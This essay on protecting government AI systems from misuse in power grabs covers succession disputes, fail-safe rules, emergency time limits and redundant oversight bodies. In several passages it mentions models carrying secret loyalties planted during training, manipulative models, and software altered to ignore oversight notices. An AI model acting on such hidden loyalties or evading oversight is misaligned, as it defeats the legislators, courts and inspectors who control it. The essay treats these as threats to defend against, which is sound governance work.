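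The vote depended on soldiers who held back. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag members out, and that he did not do so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the assembly's district. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the soldiers refrained from violence against civilians and that at least one bowed in apology as they left.

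The constitution's design and the soldiers' restraint each did something that the other could not. The constitution set a clear threshold that members could reach in one night without a court or the president's consent, and the vote gave soldiers a lawful reason to go home. But members had to get into the building to vote, and keeping out 40 of the 190 who voted would have left the assembly one vote short. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If robots that obeyed only the president had reached the building first, the same constitution might have achieved nothing.

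### Estonia's registers in Luxembourg

In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases, including the population and land registers, in a data centre there. The agreement gives this "data embassy" legal protection similar to that of an ordinary embassy, so Luxembourg's officials can't enter or search it without Estonia's consent.

Estonia keeps copies of its government registers in Luxembourg, so an invader who captured the government's computers in Tallinn could not erase the record of who is a citizen or who owns which house. A government in exile could use the copies to restore services. This reduces what an invader would gain by destroying the registers, but the invader could still read any data it captured, and a second site gives thieves another target. No invader has tested the arrangement. If a new regime in Tallinn and a government in exile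 both sent instructions to Luxembourg, the copies would not help Luxembourg decide which to follow.

### Whose orders count

A government AI system would be safer if it took orders from the person listed as president in a signed register, rather than from whoever controls the president's account. Obeying the account is simpler, but anyone who seized it would control the system. Changing an entry in the register could require signatures from three of five bodies, such as the Speaker, the chief justice, the electoral commission, the cabinet and the leader of the opposition, so a stolen password would not be enough to get someone listed as president.

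Another approach is to have the AI decide what the law requires. Forethought supports work on "law-following AI", which would follow the law rather than just its instructions, but lists open questions such as which laws it should follow and how it should judge whether an act is illegal. The law may also be unclear in a succession dispute. For example, scholars disagree about whether bumping is constitutional, and the AI would have to take a side. Whoever trained it could then choose the winner, which would make training a way to seize the presidency.

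An AI system can at least recognise a dispute and stop favouring either claimant. It needs a clear trigger for this, such as a signed notice from the deputy leader and most of the cabinet, or from a third of the legislature. If a single minister could trigger it, an attacker would need only one minister to freeze the government's AI.

Under the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president takes over immediately. If the president objects, the vice president and cabinet have four days to repeat their declaration. Congress must then meet within 48 hours if it isn't in session and decide within 21 days, and it takes two thirds of both houses to keep the president out. The dispute could last 27 days. The vice president acts as president while Congress decides, but the text is less clear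 about who has command during the four days after the president objects. People can consult lawyers about that, but an AI system that receives thousands of orders an hour needs to be told in advance whose orders to follow.

The procedure also requires a vice president. Bordewich warns that it doesn't cover cases where both the president and vice president are incapacitated.

### Stopping and carrying on

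If every AI system shuts down (fails closed) during a dispute over who controls it, a foreign enemy could disarm the country by provoking a dispute. But if every system keeps running (fails open), whoever already controls the robots keeps them. Nuclear command faces the same always/never dilemma, but with AI a government can choose separately for each function whether systems fail open or closed.

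| Function | During a dispute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, pensions and tax | Carry on under existing rules | Stopping them would harm the public and settle nothing |
| Defence against foreign attack | Carry on under orders given before the dispute | An enemy could otherwise exploit the confusion |
| Police and military robots at home | Withdraw and accept no new missions | They are what a plotter most needs |
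| Surveillance of politicians and protesters | Stop, but keep the records | It would help one claimant find the other's supporters |
| Changes to the AI's training, logs or list of authorised users | Refuse | A claimant could make a brief advantage permanent |

A claimant would try to move orders from one row to another, perhaps by describing opponents as foreign agents, much as Yoon spoke of anti-state forces. Forethought suggests geofencing autonomous weapons, which means building in limits on where they can operate. A missile battery that can't fire at targets in its own capital is safer during a dispute, but less useful against an enemy who has reached the city.

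### Who decides, and how soon

South Korea's assembly voted within three hours. Asia Business Daily's *Unanimous Decision by Constitutional Court Justices* reports that the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office 111 days after the assembly impeached him. That pace is normal for a careful trial but much too slow for deciding who commands an army that same night. The assembly could name a temporary commander within hours, and a court could review the decision within a few days and hold a full trial later. The assembly and the court should both use their membership lists from before the dispute, so that a claimant can't expel opponents first.

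The assembly must also be able to meet. Congress has policies for meeting elsewhere if the Capitol is unavailable, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2022 commission recommended an amendment that would also allow remote sessions, as long as at least half of each house took part and every member received notice and access. Remote voting would make a blockade of the building less effective, but it would be open to hacking and impersonation. Members could reduce those risks by voting with physical security keys from several supervised sites.

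Approvals for emergency powers should expire after a fixed time. Eisenhower's delegation of nuclear authority ended when a commander could reach the president again, which the commander could easily misjudge or lie about. In South Korea, martial law continued unless the assembly voted to end it, so President Yoon had a reason to keep members out. If emergency control of domestic robots instead lapsed after 12 hours unless the assembly voted to extend it, a president who kept members out would lose that control. A foreign attacker could exploit this rule by scattering the legislature, which is another reason to refill seats quickly and to exempt defence against other countries from the time limit.

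### AI that the president can't switch off

Legislators and judges also need to know what the government's AI is doing. Forethought proposes that American agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Under this proposal, software could automatically flag suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or to a court like the one that approves secret surveillance. Forethought also proposes protecting whistleblowers who talk to Congress, giving legislators and judges more training and custom AI tools, and putting sunset clauses in the rules of any government-led AI project.

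An executive order already requires government AI to be truthful and politically neutral, and a Pentagon directive covers autonomous weapons. But Forethought points out that the directive could be withdrawn at any time, and hopes to put stronger rules into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway.

Reading the logs requires AI. Suppose government systems handle ten million requests a day and 20 of those are part of a plot. Auditors who read a random 1% have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 that day. After a week of similar activity the chance is about 76%, but an attempt to seize power can be over well before then, as Yoon's martial law was after six hours. An AI system can screen every request as it arrives.

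Somebody also has to act on the flags. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose software correctly identified fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. A committee that receives warnings should decide in advance who can call a session, including at night.

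An executive that supplies the legislature's AI can also withdraw it. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 shows how quickly a model can become unavailable. A legislature and the courts would be safer with their own contracts, budgets and chips, and with models from a different developer than the army's. They would also need to get new models as soon as the executive does. Forethought says that parts of the American government will get access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

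In November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House about congressional inquiries and to withhold anything it considers privileged, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Companies that disobey may lose their contracts. The administration says the order protects its privileges from congressional overreach. The order applies to all contractors, which would include AI companies that sell to the government, so Congress may find it harder to learn from them how agencies use their models. Logs sent directly to Congress would avoid this problem.

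### One night with two presidents

A hypothetical country has a 300-member assembly, a cabinet of 18 and thousands of security robots. At 10 pm on a Friday, the president declares an emergency, accuses the vice president of treason and orders the robots to seal the assembly. Twenty minutes later, the vice president and 12 ministers declare the president unfit and order the robots to let its members in.

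If the robots blocking the assembly's doors obey only the president's account, the assembly can't vote, and there are no soldiers whom anyone could persuade to stand aside. A court may rule for the vice president months later, but someone will have to enforce the ruling. Control of the president's account is therefore almost as valuable as control of the country.

Suppose the government had adopted the rules above. The signed notice from the vice president and the ministers puts every system into dispute mode at 10:20. The robots return to their depots, because a robot that stopped in a doorway would still block it. Air defences keep working under Thursday's orders. The president sends 400 loyal guards to the assembly instead, and they keep most members out. But 90 members are already inside, and another 75 join from two alternate sites. At 12:50 am, 158 of them vote to make the vice president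 acting president for seven days. Three of the five bodies sign the new entry in the register, and the systems begin to accept the vice president's orders.

Because the vice president could be the plotter, the acting president can't change the AI's training or its list of users, and a court hears both sides on Monday. If the judges find that the president was fit, the president returns to office. The emergency declaration lapses on Saturday morning, so neither side gains lasting control.

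The president could also cut the connection to the alternate sites before the vote. Only the 90 members in the building could then vote, and nobody would become acting president. But the robots would stay in their depots, and the emergency would still end at 10 am. The president would gain a delay and 400 guards, who could help the president resist arrest, as presidential security forces did for Yoon in the weeks after his impeachment. A government may need loyal police to remove such guards.

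These rules fail if the president's engineers have secretly altered the robots to ignore the notice. Inspectors from the legislature could test for this with unannounced drills and check attestations of the software, but both might miss a hidden loyalty that appears only in a real crisis. The vice president and ten ministers could also misuse the notice to take robots off the streets during a riot, and human police would have to keep order until the assembly voted. A country that had replaced most of its police with robots could not safely withdraw them for even one night, so it would need enough human officers before adopting the rule.

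## Redundant oversight bodies

The rules for a disputed presidency rely on courts, legislators and inspectors to notice when someone breaks them. A government can give several of these overseers the same job, so that a plotter who captures one still has to get past the others. How well this works depends on what each overseer can do and who can dismiss them.

### What an overseer can do

Some overseers must approve an action before it happens, so a training run that needs approval from three bodies can't start until the last one signs. Other overseers can halt an action that would otherwise go ahead, as a judge can with an injunction. Inspectors can only examine and report, so someone else has to act on what they find.

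| Kind of overseer | If nobody does anything | What capturing one gives | What capturing all of them gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers who must all agree | The action waits | The power to block | Permission for anything |
| Bodies that can each order a halt | The action goes ahead | The power to block, and one fewer opponent | Freedom from interruption |
| Inspectors | The action goes ahead | Warning of inquiries, whistleblowers' names and a false report | Secrecy |

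Approvers and bodies that can order a halt are equally useful to a blackmailer, because either can block a project. But a president can keep a project going by dismissing everyone able to order a halt, whereas dismissing every approver leaves it unable to proceed.

Capturing an inspector may be more useful to plotters than the inspector's lack of formal power suggests, because staff who suspect a plot would then be reporting it to the plotters.

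### Why overlap can help

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought government also needed parts that could take over when others failed.

One reason to have redundant oversight bodies is that independent failures rarely coincide, as with the holders of a divided key. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems*, which the blog Farnam Street quotes, gives the example of a car with two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it.

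Overlap also exposes mistakes. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), writes that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If a single office puts the risk from a new model at 2%, nobody has another figure to compare it with. A second office's estimate of 40% would show that at least one of the two is wrong and give people a reason to find out which.

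Reformers usually want to eliminate redundancy. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) describes how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used its budgeting system to find duplicates, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, and keep only the best. Someone who wants to abolish an overseer can use the same reasoning as a respectable excuse, because a second inspectorate that has never found anything looks like a waste of money.

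### When each overseer leaves it to the others

Unlike a backup brake circuit, an official may work less hard when someone else is assigned the same task. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Having several agencies can help the leader when their aims differ from the leader's. It helps less when even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants. Each agency may then prefer to let another do the work, and several can achieve less than one would alone.

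That is a worrying result for AI, because honest overseers all want somebody to catch the plot. A standard model called the volunteer's dilemma shows how the problem grows. Suppose an investigation costs an overseer *c* and always finds the plot, and a missed plot costs every overseer *L*. If *n* overseers behave alike and can't coordinate, each stays idle with a probability *q* at which investigating and waiting are equally attractive:

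*c* = *L* × *q*^(*n* − 1).

The chance that all *n* overseers stay idle is *q*^*n* = (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If an investigation costs 1 and a missed plot costs 10, a lone overseer always investigates. Two overseers both stay idle 1% of the time, five all stay idle 5.6% of the time, and ten 7.7%. With five overseers, each investigates less than half the time.

Real investigations often fail, which is a reason to have more than one overseer. The model shows that each extra overseer needs its own incentive to investigate. A legislature could require each body to record its findings before it sees anyone else's. It could also plant harmless fake violations and publish how many each body catches, so that an overseer can't go unnoticed when it leaves the work to others.

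Ting also finds that a leader may not need several agencies if the leader can take the task away from one that performs badly. But the same power lets a leader get rid of an agency that performs too well.

### When more guards make theft easier

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar doubts to nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argues that adding guards can reduce security, partly because it can lead to shirking and partly because every guard is a potential insider threat. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, and adding more bodyguards of the same kind would have given more people the opportunity.

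AI overseers need access to weights, logs or training code, so each new body adds a risk that someone on its staff will steal them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a plot, and each overseer has a 70% chance of catching it and a 1% chance of employing someone who steals the weights, with all these chances independent.

| Overseers | Chance of a missed plot | Chance of a theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
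| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

If a theft is as bad as a missed plot, two overseers are best here, and four are no better than one. If overseers worked inside the developer's secure systems and never held a copy of the weights, the theft figures would be lower, and that would justify having more overseers.

Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected take more risks. For example, a company with three monitoring teams might let its AI agents change code without human approval. If the extra teams halve the chance that any one agent causes a disaster, but the company then runs three times as many agents, the expected number of disasters rises by half. A government can limit this by approving a fixed level of permissions and refusing to raise that level merely because it has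 added another overseer.

### Rival armed forces

The best evidence on redundant guards comes from rulers who distrust their own armies. Many set up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the army's command, a practice called counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin studied it in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and case studies of coup attempts.

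De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. Plotters have to win over or defeat a force with its own commanders and communications, which makes it harder to persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded. But counterbalancing did not reliably deter attempts. Creating a new force could provoke one, because regular officers resented the loss of money and status. Coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were also more likely to turn into civil wars, since an armed rival has both the motive and the means to resist.

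In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment that answered to him, and the officers who overthrew him in February 1966 counted its privileges among their grievances. The guard resisted at his residence before surrendering.

Rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create a rival force, so some of the attempts that followed might have happened anyway. This problem affects the finding about attempts more than the finding about success.

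Some of this applies to civilian overseers. A second inspectorate should have its own staff, budget and communications, just as a rival force needs its own chain of command. The dangerous period is probably between the legislature announcing a new overseer and the overseer being able to work, because an executive who fears its findings has a reason to act before it can start. It would be safer to hire the staff and arrange their access first, then give the body all its powers at once.

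Other parts of the comparison don't carry over. Inspectors have no weapons, so their disputes are unlikely to start a civil war, but they also can't hold a building against soldiers, and they depend on other people to act on their reports. A presidential guard normally answers to the president, so it offers protection from the army but does nothing to protect the country from the president. Several AI overseers who all answer to a president would have the same limitation.

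### Seventeen inspectors in one evening

Inspectors general look for fraud and abuse inside American government agencies. A president may dismiss them, but federal law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice or the reasons. The dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet agencies, and the eight inspectors who later sued had each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

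Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight fired watchdogs. She reasoned that the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She postponed a decision on back pay. The case was still open in July 2026, when both sides were preparing to ask for a final judgment.

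So the notice rule has not yet had any consequences for the president. A stronger rule would keep an inspector in office, with full access, until the 30 days had passed and a court had confirmed that Congress received the reasons. That would give Congress a month to react, although the president could still remove the inspector afterward.

Someone trying to capture an oversight body may gain more by replacing its inspector than by leaving the post empty. Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Trump also replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices. One of them, at the Education Department, had written to Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. Whether or not the letter was the reason for the replacement, other acting heads could see the risk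 of writing a similar one.

### Commissioners who serve at the president's pleasure

Congress used to protect some regulators by giving them several commissioners, whom the president could dismiss only for a good reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will too.

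The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for instance by issuing rules, deciding cases or suing. A board that licenses AI training runs would exercise that power, so a president could almost certainly dismiss its members.

On the same day, the court protected the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, because the administration had not let the Federal Reserve official argue her case. The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and the majority's answer doesn't help anyone who wants to design another exempt body.

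The majority had a serious argument. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials stay accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove those officials. Removal also repairs some kinds of capture, since a president can immediately dismiss a commissioner whom an AI company has bribed. But the power is dangerous when the president is the one who needs watching, which is the case Forethought worries about most.

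Protection for ordinary staff is stronger but uncertain. The Justice Department dismissed the prosecutor Maurene Comey in July 2025, citing the president's constitutional powers. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) considered whether Congress may allow such dismissals only when they improve the service, and only after notice and a chance to reply. *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ's Workforce* (Lorrain, 2026) reports that Furman ruled the dismissal illegal in October 2026 and ordered the department to reinstate her, and that the department has appealed. Even if she wins, she will have been out of her job for well over a year.

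Members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such complaints from federal workers, have lost their own protection from dismissal. An appeals court upheld Trump's dismissal of one member in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). In March 2026 the board accepted the administration's argument that the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction. Another appeals court later agreed to have all its judges review that decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The board may have found the argument convincing, but its members had little job security themselves when they made the decision.

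### Many bodies, one person

Suppose a plot succeeds only if an inspector general, a regulatory commission and a team of career lawyers all fail to stop it, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. The plot then succeeds 0.1% of the time. If one person can replace the leaders of all three, and there is a 5% chance that this person is behind the plot, the chance of success rises to about 5%, fifty times higher. Adding a fourth or fifth body under the same person would barely lower it.

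| American overseer | Who can remove its head | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The president, with notice that no court has yet enforced | Inspect and report |
| Regulatory commissioner | The president, probably at will | Make rules, decide cases and sue |
| Comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office | Congress | Inspect and report |
| Federal judge | Congress, by impeachment | Order a halt, if somebody sues |
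| State attorney general | The state's voters or institutions | Enforce state law against companies |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive for Congress. Congress can remove its head but the president can't, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO can therefore only inspect. Forethought wants it to have more capacity to audit AI in national security, which seems sensible because developers can do little of this auditing themselves. Their government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how agencies use their models.

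Several oversight bodies under one president are still slightly better than a single body. Dismissing five people takes longer and attracts more attention than dismissing one, and some may speak out as they leave. The Senate may also refuse to confirm replacements.

Voting rules can make those advantages much larger. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a minimum number of members or a supermajority before an agency acts. For example, a five-member AI board with two opposition members might need four votes to approve a training run. If the threshold falls when seats are empty, a president can dismiss both opponents and get approval from the remaining three. If it stays at four, the dismissals leave the board unable to approve the run.

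The same rule would be harmful if the board's job were to halt a run already under way, because an empty board would never order a halt. Expiring permits like those described earlier would avoid this problem if each renewal needed four votes. A president could still stop a project by dismissing board members. The Congressional Research Service also warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act.

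### States, Washington and Brussels

American states are much more independent of the president than federal agencies are, because nobody in Washington can dismiss a governor. New York adopted a law similar to California's SB 53 in December 2025, so a company that captured one state's regulator would still have to deal with the other's.

Congress could remove both in a single vote by passing a law that overrides state rules on AI, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the three-year freeze in the June 2026 House draft did not advance, so the states keep their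 powers for now.

There are some good arguments for pre-emption. Without it, a developer may face fifty sets of rules, and one badly written state law could slow the whole industry. As a compromise, Congress could set a single standard and let every state enforce it. Companies would follow only one set of rules, and a president who told federal regulators to ignore a violation could not stop a state from suing. But states generally can't regulate the federal government, so this protects against a rogue company much better than against a rogue president.

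The European Union's AI Act makes the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the only body that can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most products that companies build with these models. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model but can't restrict the model.

In the EU, only the AI Office can order a halt to a frontier model, though several other bodies can complain to it. Someone who captured the office could let a dangerous model stay on sale in all 27 countries. A national authority that needed information about the model would have to ask the same office for it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its staff answer to the commissioners. But no single EU politician has as much control over the other overseers as an American president has, because the Commission can't dismiss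 national regulators, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission.

A simple improvement would be to let any five national authorities together suspend a model for two weeks while a court reviewed the evidence. They could then suspend a dangerous model even if someone had captured the AI Office. Requiring five authorities would also prevent anyone from blocking a safe model by capturing only one small country's regulator.

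Extra regulators help less if they all examine the same stage of the AI life cycle. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, favour spreading AI governance across many centres of power, but they also describe the present overlap as an incoherent patchwork. They cite an MIT mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on the period after release. A loyalty planted in a system during training could get past all of them.

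### A board, an audit team and one telephone

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design for oversight inside a single government AI project. It has seven features: a system for reporting dangers, procedures for pausing, a board, separate audit and risk teams, a division that plans for international crises, a project to develop ways of verifying treaties, and a plan for research done by AI.

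The project would have four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training, after it, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more data or systems. At each one, the technical staff would have to present the board with evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The internal audit team would check that staff followed the rules and that the rules worked. The risk team would be separate so that managers who wanted to continue couldn't skew its numbers.

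Employees could also use a dissent channel modelled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. Three people from outside the employee's chain of command would review the complaint, and a surrogate could present it to keep the employee's name secret. The employee could appeal the decision. The channel would be much better than a suggestion box because somebody would have to resolve the disagreement.

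The design is meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from its scope. It is still worth examining for single points of capture, because a government in a hurry might adopt it unchanged.

| Part of the design | Who could capture or disable it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The president, who would appoint its members and could probably dismiss them | Four votes for any approval, however many seats are empty |
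| Emergency pause | Whoever controls the one person who carries it out | Several people at each site, any of whom can pause |
| Internal audit | The president, if a special inspector general leads it | A second audit by the GAO |
| Risk estimates | Whoever trained the model that makes the forecasts | Models from another developer |
| Dissent channel | The audit team, whose members might hear the cases | At least one reviewer from outside the project |
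| Emergency alerts | The agency that transmits them | A second route that reaches Congress |

The most surprising weakness is that a single designated person would carry out an emergency pause, although any member of the technical staff could ask for one. The data centres would have no outside network connection, so even the president would have to go through this person. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rotating the job and keeping its holder away from the model, in case the model is manipulative. Neither precaution helps if plotters choose who is on duty. Allowing any of several people to pause would cause more false alarms, but the design already requires senior approval for long pauses, so a mistake or sabotage might cause only an hour's pause.

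The emergency alerts are modelled on an American system that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The National Security Agency might run the new version. Alerts would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the audit and risk teams. Congressional leaders should receive them too, because the executive branch officials all work for the president, who could be the source of the danger.

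The board's narrow scope is a further limitation that no voting rule can fix. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine it as far as possible to technical safety, partly to stop it from becoming too powerful, and leave strategic uses to the rest of the government. A model that works exactly as intended could pass every checkpoint and then help a president plan to stay in office illegally. Forethought's idea of a board with members from several institutions, with compulsory outside audits, would protect better against this danger if the board could also refuse particular uses.

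### Staff, delay and blame

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people understand both AI and auditing, and suggests recruiting the board and the audit team from much the same small group of organisations. Two teams that share former colleagues, training and perhaps future employers are less independent than their formal separation implies.

AI could make the shortage much worse. If it speeds up development thirtyfold, human review may need at least thirty times as many hours to keep up. A team of 20 would have to grow to 600, and three redundant teams would need 1,800 people. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a firm limit on how much the project may speed up. Without one, the overseers would have to choose between checking a thirtieth of the work and letting AI do most of the checking.

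Overlapping overseers also create work for the people they oversee. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in partnerships between governments and private contractors in China, contractors' compliance costs rose with the overlap between agencies, though not linearly. An AI project might similarly face duplicate forms and conflicting instructions. It could avoid some of these problems by submitting one set of evidence to every overseer, as long as each overseer can still demand more and collect its own.

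Reviews cause less delay if they happen at the same time. Three two-week reviews take six weeks one after another, but two weeks in parallel. Even then, if each has an independent 20% chance of running late, at least one will be late almost half the time.

When something goes wrong, each body can claim that another was responsible. The board may have relied on the risk team, which relied on the auditors, who assumed that the board had asked for better tests. A law could reduce this blame-shifting by assigning every serious danger a lead overseer, who must sign a conclusion in their own name, and a second overseer, who must repeat part of the work. Their work would still overlap, but neither could assume that it was someone else's job.

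### Overseers who ask the same model

Overseers will need AI to read millions of logs, and the obvious choice for all of them is the best available model. Suppose three bodies each use AI that misses 10% of plots. If the misses are independent, all three bodies miss 0.1% of plots. If they use the same model in the same way, all three miss 10%. If they use different models that have half of their misses in common, all three still miss about 5%.

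Overseers that share a model also lose the advantage Landau saw in overlap, because they no longer expose one another's errors. Three offices that put the same question to the same model will usually get similar answers, and a minister who reads three matching reports will be more confident than one who reads a single report, without having any better reason to be.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the risk team use the project's own models for forecasting, if the board approved. These models may be the best forecasters available, and the team could run them on site. But a model with a secret loyalty could then help estimate how dangerous its own deployment would be. The risk team should at least compare the model's forecasts with those of an older model or a competitor's, and investigate large differences before the board votes.

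Planting fake violations would help here too. If all three overseers miss the same one, they probably share a weakness, even if their contracts list different software suppliers. A legislature could then pay one of them to change models, or to have people read a random sample of the logs without AI.
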